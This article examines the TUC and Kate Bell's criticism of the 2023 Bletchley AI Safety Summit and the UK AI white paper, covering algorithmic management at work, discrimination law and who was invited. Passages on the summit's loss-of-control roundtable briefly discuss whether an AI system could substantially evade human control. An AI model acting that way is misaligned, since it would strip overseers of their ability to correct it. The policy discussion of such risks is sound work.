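# Kate Bell and the TUC's criticism of the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

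## Kate Bell, the TUC and its work on AI before the summit

Kate Bell is a British trade union official and policy specialist who has been assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British trade unions belong, since 2023. In October 2023, days before the UK government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, she and the TUC complained that ministers had shut out workers and civil society organisations, such as charities, campaign groups and unions. The TUC also helped to make the complaint in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The complaint reflected a disagreement about which dangers of AI deserve attention first. The TUC had spent three years studying the software that employers use to hire, watch and dismiss people, while the government had called the summit to discuss the most powerful AI models of the day and the catastrophes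 they might cause.

### Bell's career and the TUC

Bell came to the union movement from social policy. According to the TUC's biography, she was head of policy and public affairs for a local authority and worked for the Labour Party and two charities, Child Poverty Action Group and Gingerbread, which supports single parents. She advised Ed Miliband on work and pensions while he was Labour leader, according to *Kate Bell*, a speaker's profile from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques. She joined the TUC in July 2016 as head of its economic and social affairs department, at first to cover leave, and stayed. The department dealt with economic policy, social security, pensions and employment rights.

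The TUC credits Bell with its campaign for a £15 minimum wage and with a leading part in securing the furlough scheme, under which the state paid most of the wages of people whom the pandemic kept from working. Until January 2024 she sat on the Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage. In an article on her Social Europe author page, she argued for a four-day week as a way to share the benefits of automation.

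The TUC (2022) announced Kate Bell's appointment as assistant general secretary on 6 December 2022. She took up the post in 2023, alongside Paul Nowak, who became general secretary that January. Byline Times interviewed her as the TUC's deputy leader in April 2026 for *TUC Deputy Leader Says Labour Must Shout Louder About Workers’ Rights* (2026), and the TUC's website still listed her as assistant general secretary in June 2026. She also sits on the council that advises ministers on industrial policy, according to the UK government's *Industrial Strategy Advisory Council member*.

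The TUC leaves workplace campaigns and most bargaining to its member unions. According to its *General Council Report 2026* (2026), it coordinates them, trains their representatives and lobbies the government. When it appointed Bell, the TUC had 48 member unions with 5.5 million members; Nowak, in nen.press' *TUC* (2026), put the figures at 47 and 5.3 million. The TUC says it stands up for everyone who works for a living, but its unions' members are a minority of British workers. On a matter such as AI, it can therefore claim to speak for all workers but has a mandate from only some of them.

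### The survey of workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, allocate work to, monitor, assess, discipline or dismiss workers. The legal scholar Jeremias Prassl used the phrase in a 2018 book about the gig economy, where an app matches the worker to the job, rates the result and may bar the worker from further jobs. The TUC argued that ordinary employers had begun to do the same. In the TUC's *Technology managing people* (2020), one worker described how automated software had opened a sickness absence review, although doctors' notes explained the absences and the employer had authorised some of them. Software can do this just by counting days of absence, if no manager checks the count.

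To find out how common such things were, the TUC ran two surveys in the summer of 2020. Nearly 1,000 workers answered most questions in one, and over 100 union representatives answered the other. The respondents were mostly union members, many of them in education, health and public administration, and the TUC warned that they were not representative. It also commissioned a poll from BritainThinks, which questioned 2,133 workers in England and Wales online between 31 July and 5 August. BritainThinks weighted the answers to match the working population by age, gender, socioeconomic grade, hours and job security. The TUC published the results on 30 November 2020.

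Among those respondents, 25 per cent had experience of technology that made or informed decisions about holidays, 22 per cent about absence, 15 per cent about performance ratings, and 14 per cent each about shifts and the allocation of work. These figures are probably too high for the workforce as a whole, since 17 per cent of the TUC's respondents reported software that scans CVs for key words when asked about hiring, while only 7 per cent of the BritainThinks sample reported CV-screening software. The TUC suspected the figures were too low, because people often cannot tell that software has been used to judge them. It pointed out that 89 per cent of those who answered said "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether such tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge. But people who answered "not sure" were not reporting a tool, so the figure is better evidence that workers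 lacked information than that employers were using hidden software.

In *‘Technology managing people’*, a review of the TUC's research, the University of Sheffield labour lawyer Atkinson described a union representative's account of a redundancy exercise in which an automated system scored the staff and no human took part at any stage. Automated dismissal was rare, though. Atkinson noted that only 6 per cent of respondents had known technology to make or inform a decision to start disciplinary proceedings, and only 3 per cent had known it to end or withdraw their work. He concluded that automated dismissal seemed largely confined to gig platforms, but he still thought the spread of these systems was an urgent matter for labour law because they widen the employer's advantage in power and information.

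The evidence on attitudes is firmer because it comes from the weighted poll. Only 28 per cent of workers were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, and 75 per cent agreed that the law should require employers to consult and reach agreement with workers before introducing new forms of monitoring. When BritainThinks polled 2,209 workers for the TUC a year later, the share who reported surveillance or monitoring had risen from 53 to 60 per cent, an increase unlikely to be due to chance alone in samples of that size.

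All these figures measure management by software in general, some of it AI. The TUC told respondents that AI meant computers carrying out tasks "that you'd usually expect to be completed by a human", a definition that includes much ordinary rota and payroll software. The fieldwork also took place two years before the release of ChatGPT.

### The gaps in the law

The TUC then asked two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters of Cloisters chambers, how far existing law could control these systems. In *Technology Managing People*, Allen and Masters (2021) found that it could do so to a considerable extent. Under the Equality Act 2010's ban on indirect discrimination, an employer may not apply a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of one sex, race or other protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. They argued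 that an algorithm counts as such a practice and that courts would probably treat the data behind it the same way, though no British court had yet confirmed this.

They tested the argument on a case built from academic research into Facebook. A company places a neutrally worded advertisement for a job in science or engineering, and the platform's learning algorithm shows it to men 20 per cent more often than to women. The algorithm is the practice, and a woman who would have applied has suffered the disadvantage. The company may argue that it wanted to reach suitable candidates, but this defence would probably fail because it could have posted the job on a specialist site open to everyone. The woman therefore has a good legal case, but she is unlikely ever to learn that the advertisement existed.

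A December 2020 ruling by the labour court in Bologna gave them some support. Applying Italian provisions similar to the British ones, the court held that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly through an app that sorted its riders into three priority groups by scores for reliability and flexibility. As Allen and Masters read the case, the problem was that the app ignored why a rider had cancelled late or could not work. Illness and childcare counted against a rider like any other reason, and childcare falls more often on women.

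Most of the gaps that Allen and Masters identified made it hard for workers to find out what had happened to them and do something about it. Workers had no general right to an explanation of decisions that software made about them. A hiring tool might pass from programmer to data supplier to vendor to employer, and it was hard to establish which of them had introduced a bias. The UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union, gave people the right to object to the processing of their data and not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but whether a worker could use either right depended on the employer's legal ground for processing the data. One ground was that the processing was "necessary" for the employment contract, and because that word was not closely defined, an employer might try to use it to justify almost any processing.

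Enforcement was patchy too. Generally, only employees with two years' service were protected against unfair dismissal. The UK GDPR required accurate data, but a worker harmed by false data could not sue under it in the employment tribunal, the cheap and accessible place to bring a claim. No statute obliged employers to bargain with unions over the introduction of AI, or gave workers a right to have a human make the decisions that mattered most to them.

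Allen and Masters were writing for a client that wanted reform, and they shared its aims, but they did not criticise all of the existing law. For example, they thought the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights was adequate, and asked only for binding guidance on how employers should apply it.

### The 2021 manifesto

The TUC published the legal analysis on 25 March 2021 with a short manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, adopting the lawyers' recommendations as its own demands. To avoid holding back innovation, it wanted to limit most of the new rules to "high-risk" decisions, such as who gets or loses a job. It proposed defining high risk as broadly as possible without including harmless uses, and leaving the details to guidance for each sector. This was a weakness, because so many of the new rights depended on the definition.

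For high-risk decisions the TUC asked for these changes in the law:

- a right for workers to a personalised explanation, to review by a human being and to deal with someone in person;
- a duty on employers to consult trade unions about the deployment of such systems, and to keep a register of them that staff and job applicants can read;
- a reversed burden of proof in discrimination claims, with liability for everyone in the chain from developer to employer unless they had taken reasonable steps.

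Reversing the burden of proof would address the problem of the job advertisement. The company would have to show that it had not discriminated, so a woman who cannot see inside the algorithm would no longer have to prove how it treated her. The TUC also asked for compulsory equality audits, a right to disconnect from work, and a right for workers harmed by inaccurate data to bring a tribunal claim. It wanted workers to have what it called data reciprocity, a right to collect and combine workplace data for their own use, such as evidence in a pay campaign.

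The TUC's plan combined legislation with collective bargaining. In *AI must be used to benefit workers* (LabourList, 2021), the TUC described collective bargaining as a key principle of the manifesto and explainable decisions as one of its red lines. Unions would negotiate the use of technology with each employer, with statutory rights as a minimum. The manifesto did not cover catastrophic risks from AI.

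All this work predates Bell's time as assistant general secretary. Frances O'Grady was general secretary throughout and signed the manifesto's foreword. Delegates to the TUC's 2019 Congress had passed a motion on new technology. Mary Towers, an employment rights policy officer, led the project that followed, with a working group of about 20 trade unionists and legal experts. At the time, Bell headed the department that covered employment rights, so the subject fell within her field. However, Allen and Masters thank Towers and officials of four unions by name, but not Bell. She inherited the policy when she took office in 2023. That September the TUC set up a taskforce to turn it into a draft law, the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024).

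### The Bletchley summit

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's codebreakers. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the purpose was to work out how best to manage the risks of "frontier AI". The government defined this as general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 therefore stops meeting it as better ones appear.

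The government singled out two dangers. The first was misuse, such as an AI model helping someone to mount a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems whose aims might not match human intentions. It acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate, or automate work on a mass scale, but held that other international bodies and national policies could best deal with those problems. In Britain, the main such policy was the AI white paper of March 2023. The government also included some narrow systems (those built for a single task) if they had dangerous capabilities, but software that sifts CVs or counts sick days was far from meeting that condition.

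Before the summit, Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that frontier AI was a contested term and that its definition was, for the TUC, "quite a distant and technical question". She accepted that the possible emergence of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of task) deserved attention, but said that this should not lead anyone to overlook the immediate risks.

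At the summit, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they set out a first common understanding of frontier AI and its risks and promised to build shared scientific evidence about them. They also placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of frontier models, though the declaration did not bind companies. Separately, governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan to test these models before and after release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing.

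## The dispute over who was invited and which risks were discussed

### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

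The text that the TUC published contains four complaints: that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, that the involvement of civil society organisations had been "selective and limited", that the agenda leaned too far towards speculation about remote existential risks, and that the corporations that built frontier AI were trying to shape the rules for it. Existential risks from AI are those that could lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

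The signatories contrasted the remote risks with harms that they said many millions of people already felt. For example, an algorithm might dismiss a worker, or a lender might unfairly profile an applicant by postcode. They also listed biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses as a handful of technology companies gained power. They argued that a government that dealt with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed, at the summit and in the work that followed it.

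In her own statement, Bell said that unions and wider civil society had not had "proper representation" and that working people still had no place in the discussions, although AI already influenced how employers hired, managed and dismissed them. She did not want "tech bros and politicians" alone to shape the future of AI. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that the government had excluded people experiencing harm, while public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

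Mary Towers of the TUC had asked for less. In her interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, she hoped that governments would commit to hearing a range of voices at future discussions, even if those voices were absent from this one. She also separated frontier AI from the workplace less sharply than the letter did. She said generative AI had "turbo boosted" problems that unions already knew from single-purpose software. For example, employers might use it to split a job into small tasks for different people, which would make the work less secure.

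According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the letter's signatories included the British unions Unite, Unison and Prospect; the American federation AFL-CIO, with 12.5 million workers; the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million; and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. These figures overlap, because national federations belong to the international ones, and they don't measure how many members had heard of the letter. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, also signed. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn also listed the Open Data Institute and announced that all three organisers would speak at the critics' own event, the AI and Society Forum, in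 London on the eve of the summit.

Some coverage made the list of signatories look more impressive than it was. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists as signatories both the AI Council, a former committee of experts that advised the government, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The TUC claimed only that "individuals associated to" them had signed. One was Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council. The difference matters because the Turing Institute was helping the government prepare the summit, so its signature would have been a public criticism from one of the government's partners.

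### The government's defence

Two of the people responsible for the summit gave the fullest official answer a week later, on 8 November, in evidence to MPs. They were Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, the director general for digital technologies at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither mentions the open letter in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), but together they answer most of the letter's complaints.

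Clifford had already explained on X why attendance was limited, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. He wrote that Bletchley Park was small, that the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, and that a limit of around 100 people meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He said that the only companies attending would be those building the most powerful models, so that governments could scrutinise them, and he denied that the aim was to "pull up the drawbridge" against everyone else.

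Clifford stressed to the MPs that time was short. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. More investment tended to produce more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a given model would be able to do. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Clifford doubted that commercial pressure would allow such a long delay again, and he pointed out that private companies do not know enough about the gravest biological and cyber threats to test for them. The government therefore had a few months to arrange its own tests.

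He also denied that the organisers had kept present harms off the agenda. Researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had opened the roundtables with presentations, one of which covered bias and social harms. They showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to a user whose messages suggested he or she was working class, an example that suited the TUC's case well. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was.

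Mian said that people had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction. He said the companies also worked on bias, and the civil society organisations at the summit did not all belong to one camp. He added that some of the risks people called long-term might not be far off, given how fast models were improving. Clifford agreed, and rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks altogether because 12 months was a long time in AI.

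### The guest list

The letter's signatories had to judge the guest list before it was published. The page for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees under its update of 31 October, the day after the letter. Some of the signatories did know whether they had been invited themselves.

The UK government's published list includes 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 40 companies and other industry bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. It includes no trade unions or union federations, so Bell was right on the point that concerned her most.

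The letter's phrase "selective and limited" fairly describes civil society's involvement, but Burke's talk of exclusion fits the unions much better than it fits campaigners as a whole. AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter, and both had places at the summit, Mozilla through its foundation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which study the harm that existing AI does to people, also had places, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, which are best known for their warnings about extinction. Mian was right that the list did not favour one kind of group.

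The figure of 46 is also a poor guide to how many campaigners attended. At least 17 of the 46 were universities or parts of universities, and three of the entries were the University of Oxford, its Internet Institute and its Blavatnik School of Government. The 46 also included the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body that Clifford chaired, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of Cohere, which was itself on the industry list.

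A shortage of places explains why most applicants could not attend, but not why employers had a representative body at the summit and workers had none. The list included 120 governments and organisations, so the ceiling of about 100 was not rigid. The organisers also admitted companies that do not build the most powerful models, such as Sony, the defence company Helsing and the security consultancy Trail of Bits. The industry list also included techUK, the trade association of British technology companies.

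One of the summit's roundtables dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, including inequality, and the TUC had three years of surveys and legal research on that subject. Neither witness made the better argument available to the government, that a union has no special knowledge of biological weapons or of how a model might escape control. The TUC would have had little to contribute if the summit had been about those dangers alone.

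Civil society groups inside the summit made much the same complaint as those outside. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* reproduces a statement by 12 of the organisations and individuals attending, which said the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI. Its first example of harmful AI was algorithmic management. AI Now signed both documents, so the two are not fully independent. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, also signed the statement, which supports Mian's view that the camps overlapped. It also somewhat weakens his defence, because a group concerned with catastrophes was agreeing with the critics.

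### The preparatory events

The UK government could also say that the summit was only one part of the discussion. It counted 24 events beforehand, with hundreds of participants and with ministers at most of them, and gave the limited attendance at Bletchley as one reason for them. It had worked with six named partners, none of them a union: the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. There were separate roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks, but the government announced none for unions. Individual trade unionists may have attended some of the events, but the government did not publish the participants' names.

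The government's summary of the views it heard includes only one sentence about work, which says AI might affect jobs and employment prospects, especially in the creative industries. This worry about people losing work to AI differs from the TUC's concern about employers using AI to manage workers. The summary gives more space to discrimination, which some participants wanted social scientists and civil society to help tackle.

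When the MPs asked how the government took advice on AI, Mian described "a really open approach to bringing in expertise". In response to Clark, he then confirmed that the government had abolished the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Mian thought this was because the members' terms had ended, and Clark replied that it was normal to replace them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had been the board's interim chair, signed the open letter.

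### What the roundtables discussed

On the first day the participants divided into eight roundtables. Three covered the dangers the government had put at the centre of the summit: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. A fourth covered the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. By this count, one of the four roundtables on risk covered the kind of harm the letter described, and only where frontier AI was the cause.

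The chairs' summaries, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention workers, jobs or trade unions. Their closest references are to economic opportunities, at the roundtable on society, and to skills, at the roundtable on national policy. Each summary is only a handful of bullet points, so a participant may well have raised the subject in a remark that the summary does not record. But in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), the Institute for the Future of Work, which researches the effects of technology on work, noted the day after the summit that work had not been on the formal agenda. It contrasted this with the White House's new executive order on AI and a speech that the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, left Bletchley to give, both of which dealt with work.

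The summaries support the government's position on social harms more generally. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on society, whose conclusions were as blunt as anything in the letter. The participants called the known risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality" and wanted governments to bring citizens and civil society into their advisory boards. Participants in the national policy roundtable agreed that governments should address existing risks as well as emerging ones. Schaake then signed the civil society statement, so taking part in the summit had evidently not persuaded her that the balance was right.

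Mian's word "oversold" is also hard to reconcile with what Clifford told the MPs at the same hearing, that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". He said the participants had left three large questions open, including how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, and he expected fierce international debate about that one. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, one of the invited institutions, lists a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the challenges were as the first of the summit's difficulties. The press may have exaggerated how neatly people fell into two camps, but they did disagree about which risks should come first.

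### The companies and the rules

The complaint that companies were shaping the rules is harder to settle. The government's separate invitation list for the second day included nine AI developers, all of which joined the agreement on testing. Clifford told the MPs that the agreement was not a law and that the companies could in theory withdraw from it the next day. Officials were still negotiating the details of access with three leading developers, in complex documents that were commercially sensitive and security-sensitive. These negotiations gave the three companies some influence over the rules for their own inspection, even if everyone was sincere. Officials had not asked for the full model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Clifford considered them unnecessary for the tests.

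Clifford rejected the accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argued that companies building unusually powerful technology should face extra scrutiny, and that the burden fell on a few very large corporations while small businesses that built on their models could get on with their work. This is a good reply to the usual version of the accusation, in which large companies welcome rules that only they can afford to follow. Participants in the roundtable on developers, chaired by the technology secretary Michelle Donelan, also concluded that company policies were no substitute for government standards and regulation.

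It is a weaker reply to the critics at Bletchley, who objected mainly that the companies had influence with the government and others did not. Damini Satija of Amnesty International, quoted in Amnesty International UK's *Sunak’s AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, said that the agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". Her example was Sunak's enthusiasm for using AI against benefit fraud, despite research on how such systems discriminate. That example shows the government overlooking harm done by the state, but it is weak evidence of influence by AI companies. Complaints from other businesses are stronger evidence, because investors have little in common with trade unions but made the same objection. The Next Web (2023) quoted Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, who was disappointed that the summit focused on large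 technology companies and was "shutting out" many AI start-ups.

### Was "remote" the right word?

In the autumn of 2023 the two sides agreed on the facts more than their language suggests. Sunak said on 26 October that existential risk was not something for people to lose sleep over "right now", although the consequences would be incredibly serious. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. "Remote" was therefore a reasonable description of existential risk as most of them saw it. They also found too little evidence to rule out such a system, and thought that a pause in some frontier development might be justified.

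They disagreed about how to prepare. The civil society attendees held that a society without the laws and institutions to deal with current problems would not be ready for future ones. This is convincing for measures such as independent testing, legal liability and regulators with the power to punish, which would be useful against both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous frontier model. But a duty to consult staff about rota software would do nothing to stop a terrorist from using a model to design a weapon. A government needs people who can test the model to prevent that, and Clifford had a strong case for recruiting them before the next generation of models arrived.

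Part of the letter's case has weakened since 2023. The participants in Teo's roundtable gave three reasons for thinking that AI was still fairly easy to control: it needed human prompting, it generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal, and it could do little in the real world. By 2026 these reasons were no longer reassuring, since AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This does not make extinction likely, but the signatories treated loss of control as a matter for later, and the technical obstacles that kept it distant in 2023 have been disappearing quickly. Clifford's warning that 12 months was a long time in AI has held up better than the description of such risks as "remote".

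The later summits did not develop as either side had hoped. Clifford told the MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two on the understanding that they would be AI safety summits. According to *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an opinion article in The European, the hosts in South Korea, France and India all dropped "Safety" from the title, and the emphasis moved towards growth, deployment and commercial opportunity. The article complains that academics, who had at least 17 places at Bletchley, are now losing theirs too.

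## The dispute over the 2023 AI white paper

The UK government kept everyday uses of AI largely off the Bletchley agenda, relying on a policy it had published seven months earlier. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), known as the AI white paper, it declined to propose an AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. Bell attacked the plan within three weeks, so her dispute with ministers over AI at work began well before the one over the summit's guest list.

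### What the government proposed

Under the five principles, AI systems should be safe and secure, organisations should be suitably open about how the systems work, the systems should be fair, someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest harmful decisions. The principles had no statutory force. Regulators would turn them into guidance, and a central team in government would monitor risks and coordinate the work. Ministers expected to put regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked. Even under that duty, a regulator could decide that its field needed no action.

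The UK government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a chatbot that sorts customers' queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. The government defined AI by its adaptivity, meaning that a system infers patterns from data, and its autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without continuing human control. This definition left out some of the software that worried the TUC. A program that opens an absence review after a fixed number of sick days learns nothing from data, so the white paper's principles probably did not apply to it.

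In one of the white paper's worked examples, an imaginary company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, uses AI to shortlist job applicants and risks discriminating against groups that employers have seldom chosen in the past. The government would encourage the equality and data protection regulators to write joint guidance with the inspectorate for employment agencies, covering checks for bias and ways for applicants to complain. The guidance would set out good practice for the company, but a rejected applicant would have the same legal rights as before, because the government stated that its approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

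### The case for waiting

In early 2023 it was hard to know what an AI law should contain. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months before the white paper. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but in November 2023 Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Europeans were still debating whether and how to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. A regulator can rewrite guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. Ministers also feared that complicated rules would drive out small firms, which made up almost 90 per cent of the AI sector.

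The 2023 AI white paper did not rule out legislation where there was a real gap. Its example was self-driving vehicles. The law keeps roads safe by licensing human drivers, and no regulator can adapt that system to a car driven by software through guidance alone. The TUC was in effect arguing that work also had a gap that guidance could not fill.

DeepMind, Microsoft, Rolls-Royce and techUK welcomed the approach in the UK government's press release for the white paper, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. But techUK added that the government must now prioritise building up the regulators' capacity and expertise.

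Emran Mian defended the policy to MPs at the November hearing, a day after a King's Speech that contained no AI bill. He said the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers to deal with the harms they faced. His main example was the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law across the economy. The commissioner had explained how that law applied to AI and had already taken enforcement action.

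At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Greg Clark asked to see the assessment behind this claim. Mian did not have one to hand and could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes during an election. Clark thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed adjusting. Mian replied that Parliament was already updating the law, citing the data protection bill then before it as an example. This would not have reassured the TUC, which wanted MPs to oppose much of that bill.

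Clifford gave a better answer, which was that outside the most advanced models, AI mostly changes the scale of a harm and not its kind, so regulators need more people and skills but not necessarily new powers. The argument works well for much of employment law, since an employer who rejects women because they are women breaks the law whether a manager or a program picks the candidates. It is weaker when it comes to proving a breach, because a tribunal can question a manager about a decision, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made it.

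Mian's claim was also stronger than the white paper justified. The UK government had reported in the paper that some regulators worried they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. This does not contradict Mian's claim, because a regulator without that basis might still have every power it needs against discrimination. But it gave the government a reason to look for gaps, and Mian could not show that the government had done so.

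### "Vague and flimsy"

On 18 April 2023, the TUC held a conference in London on AI at work. It invited speakers from outside the union movement, including the Conservative MP David Davis, techUK and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law. In a TUC statement, Bell called the white paper "dismal" and its commitments "vague and flimsy" and "not worth the paper they are written on". She complained that ministers had not given workers enforceable protections or regulators the resources to do their jobs.

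The TUC supported her with polling. The share of workers who feared that technology would increase unfair treatment without careful regulation rose from 61 per cent in 2020 to 72 per cent in a survey published in 2022. Support for a legal duty to consult staff before monitoring them rose from 75 to 82 per cent. These figures show that workers wanted more regulation, but a poll cannot establish what existing law fails to cover.

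The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, from June 2023, was more measured than Bell's statement. It called the context-specific approach sensible and agreed that a central body should monitor the results. It supported the white paper's principles but asked for further ones on equality, privacy, human contact and workers' right to a say. It also described the lack of any specific provision for the workplace as a serious omission and called for new legislation on AI at work and elsewhere.

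The TUC's main objection was that workers could not enforce the white paper's principles. These were addressed mainly to regulators, who could decide how far to apply them, and an employer who ignored the resulting guidance would not necessarily have broken any law. The TUC predicted that technology companies would abandon voluntary frameworks as soon as they conflicted with a marketable product. It considered the proposed duty on regulators a step in the right direction, but that duty would still not have given workers their own claim against an employer.

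The TUC also said that principles left open who was legally responsible. Responsibility was becoming harder to establish with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, because they lengthened the chain of companies that might have caused a discriminatory result. The TUC repeated its demand for liability along the whole chain.

Most of the TUC's other demands also came from the 2021 manifesto. For example, employers would have to describe any high-risk AI in the written statement of terms they must give workers, and publish their assessments of its risks to people's data. When the government asked how to monitor the new framework, the TUC called for regular independent audits. Union representatives would help carry them out, and the results would go to a regulator. The TUC also wanted public money to train those representatives, and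 a union seat on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, which the government then abolished.

The TUC's warning that Britain might become an international outlier was only partly convincing. Of its three examples, only the EU was close to passing a general AI law that would bind private employers. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was no more binding than the white paper, and Canada's compulsory impact assessments applied to the federal government's own systems.

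### Who would regulate the workplace?

The TUC named the EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as regulators whose remits covered AI at work. It saw supporting roles for the conciliation service Acas and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It did not mention the Health and Safety Executive, which the government had listed among the regulators that would apply the principles. That regulator matters where software sets a dangerous pace of work.

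Each regulator has powers over its own subject, and none is responsible for employment as a whole. If a biased tool rejected a job applicant on the basis of false data, the applicant might have a complaint for both the EHRC and the ICO. The TUC wanted Parliament to amend the regulators' powers so that they could apply the principles, and wanted guidance on which regulator should lead. It pointed to whistleblowing law, under which people already struggled to find out which regulator was responsible for a complaint with several parts.

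On resources, the TUC noted that the ICO had decided only 84 matters in a year, while the employment tribunal in England and Wales had issued 11,155 judgments. The two figures are not really comparable, because the tribunal hears disputes about everything from unpaid wages to dismissal, and a regulator can settle many complaints without a formal decision. They do support the narrower point that workers enforce their rights mainly through the tribunal, and the white paper gave them no new claims to bring there.

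The EHRC said it could not expand its work on AI without government funding, according to Computer Weekly. Public bodies often ask for more money, but the TUC, techUK and Clifford all agreed that regulators needed more capacity, so this part of Bell's complaint was well supported.

### The data protection bill

Three weeks before the white paper, the government had introduced the second version of its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. The bill would rewrite Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricted decisions made by software alone if they had legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as dismissal.

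Article 22 worked as a ban on leaving such decisions to software unless this was necessary for a contract with the person, the person consented, or another law allowed it. Under the first two exceptions, the person could still demand that a human review the decision. The bill would instead generally let organisations automate these decisions if they offered certain safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data.

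In the UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers defended the change by saying that the existing rules were "confusing and complex". People would still receive information about a decision, and could respond to it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The TUC accepted that the exceptions were too uncertain, but wanted statutory guidance to define them more tightly.

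The practical difference was smaller than talk of removing a ban suggests, because workers could already ask for human review in the cases most likely to arise at work. But employers would no longer have to show that automation was necessary, which matters to workers who do not know enough to ask for a review afterwards, or do not dare to. Both versions applied only where no human was meaningfully involved, so they did little about the more common arrangement in which software recommends a decision and a manager makes it.

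The TUC also objected that the bill would remove a requirement to consult people about high-risk data processing. Employers had to assess the impact of such processing and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. Unions used this process to get a say over new technology. The bill would also let employers refuse "vexatious" requests from workers for their own data, a test that the TUC thought gave employers too much discretion. In her April statement, Bell said ministers were refusing to regulate AI while "watering down" the protections that workers already had.

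### Was the existing law enough?

Both sides agreed that equality, employment and data protection law applied to algorithmic management, but disagreed about whether workers could use that law without new rights to information, consultation and human review.

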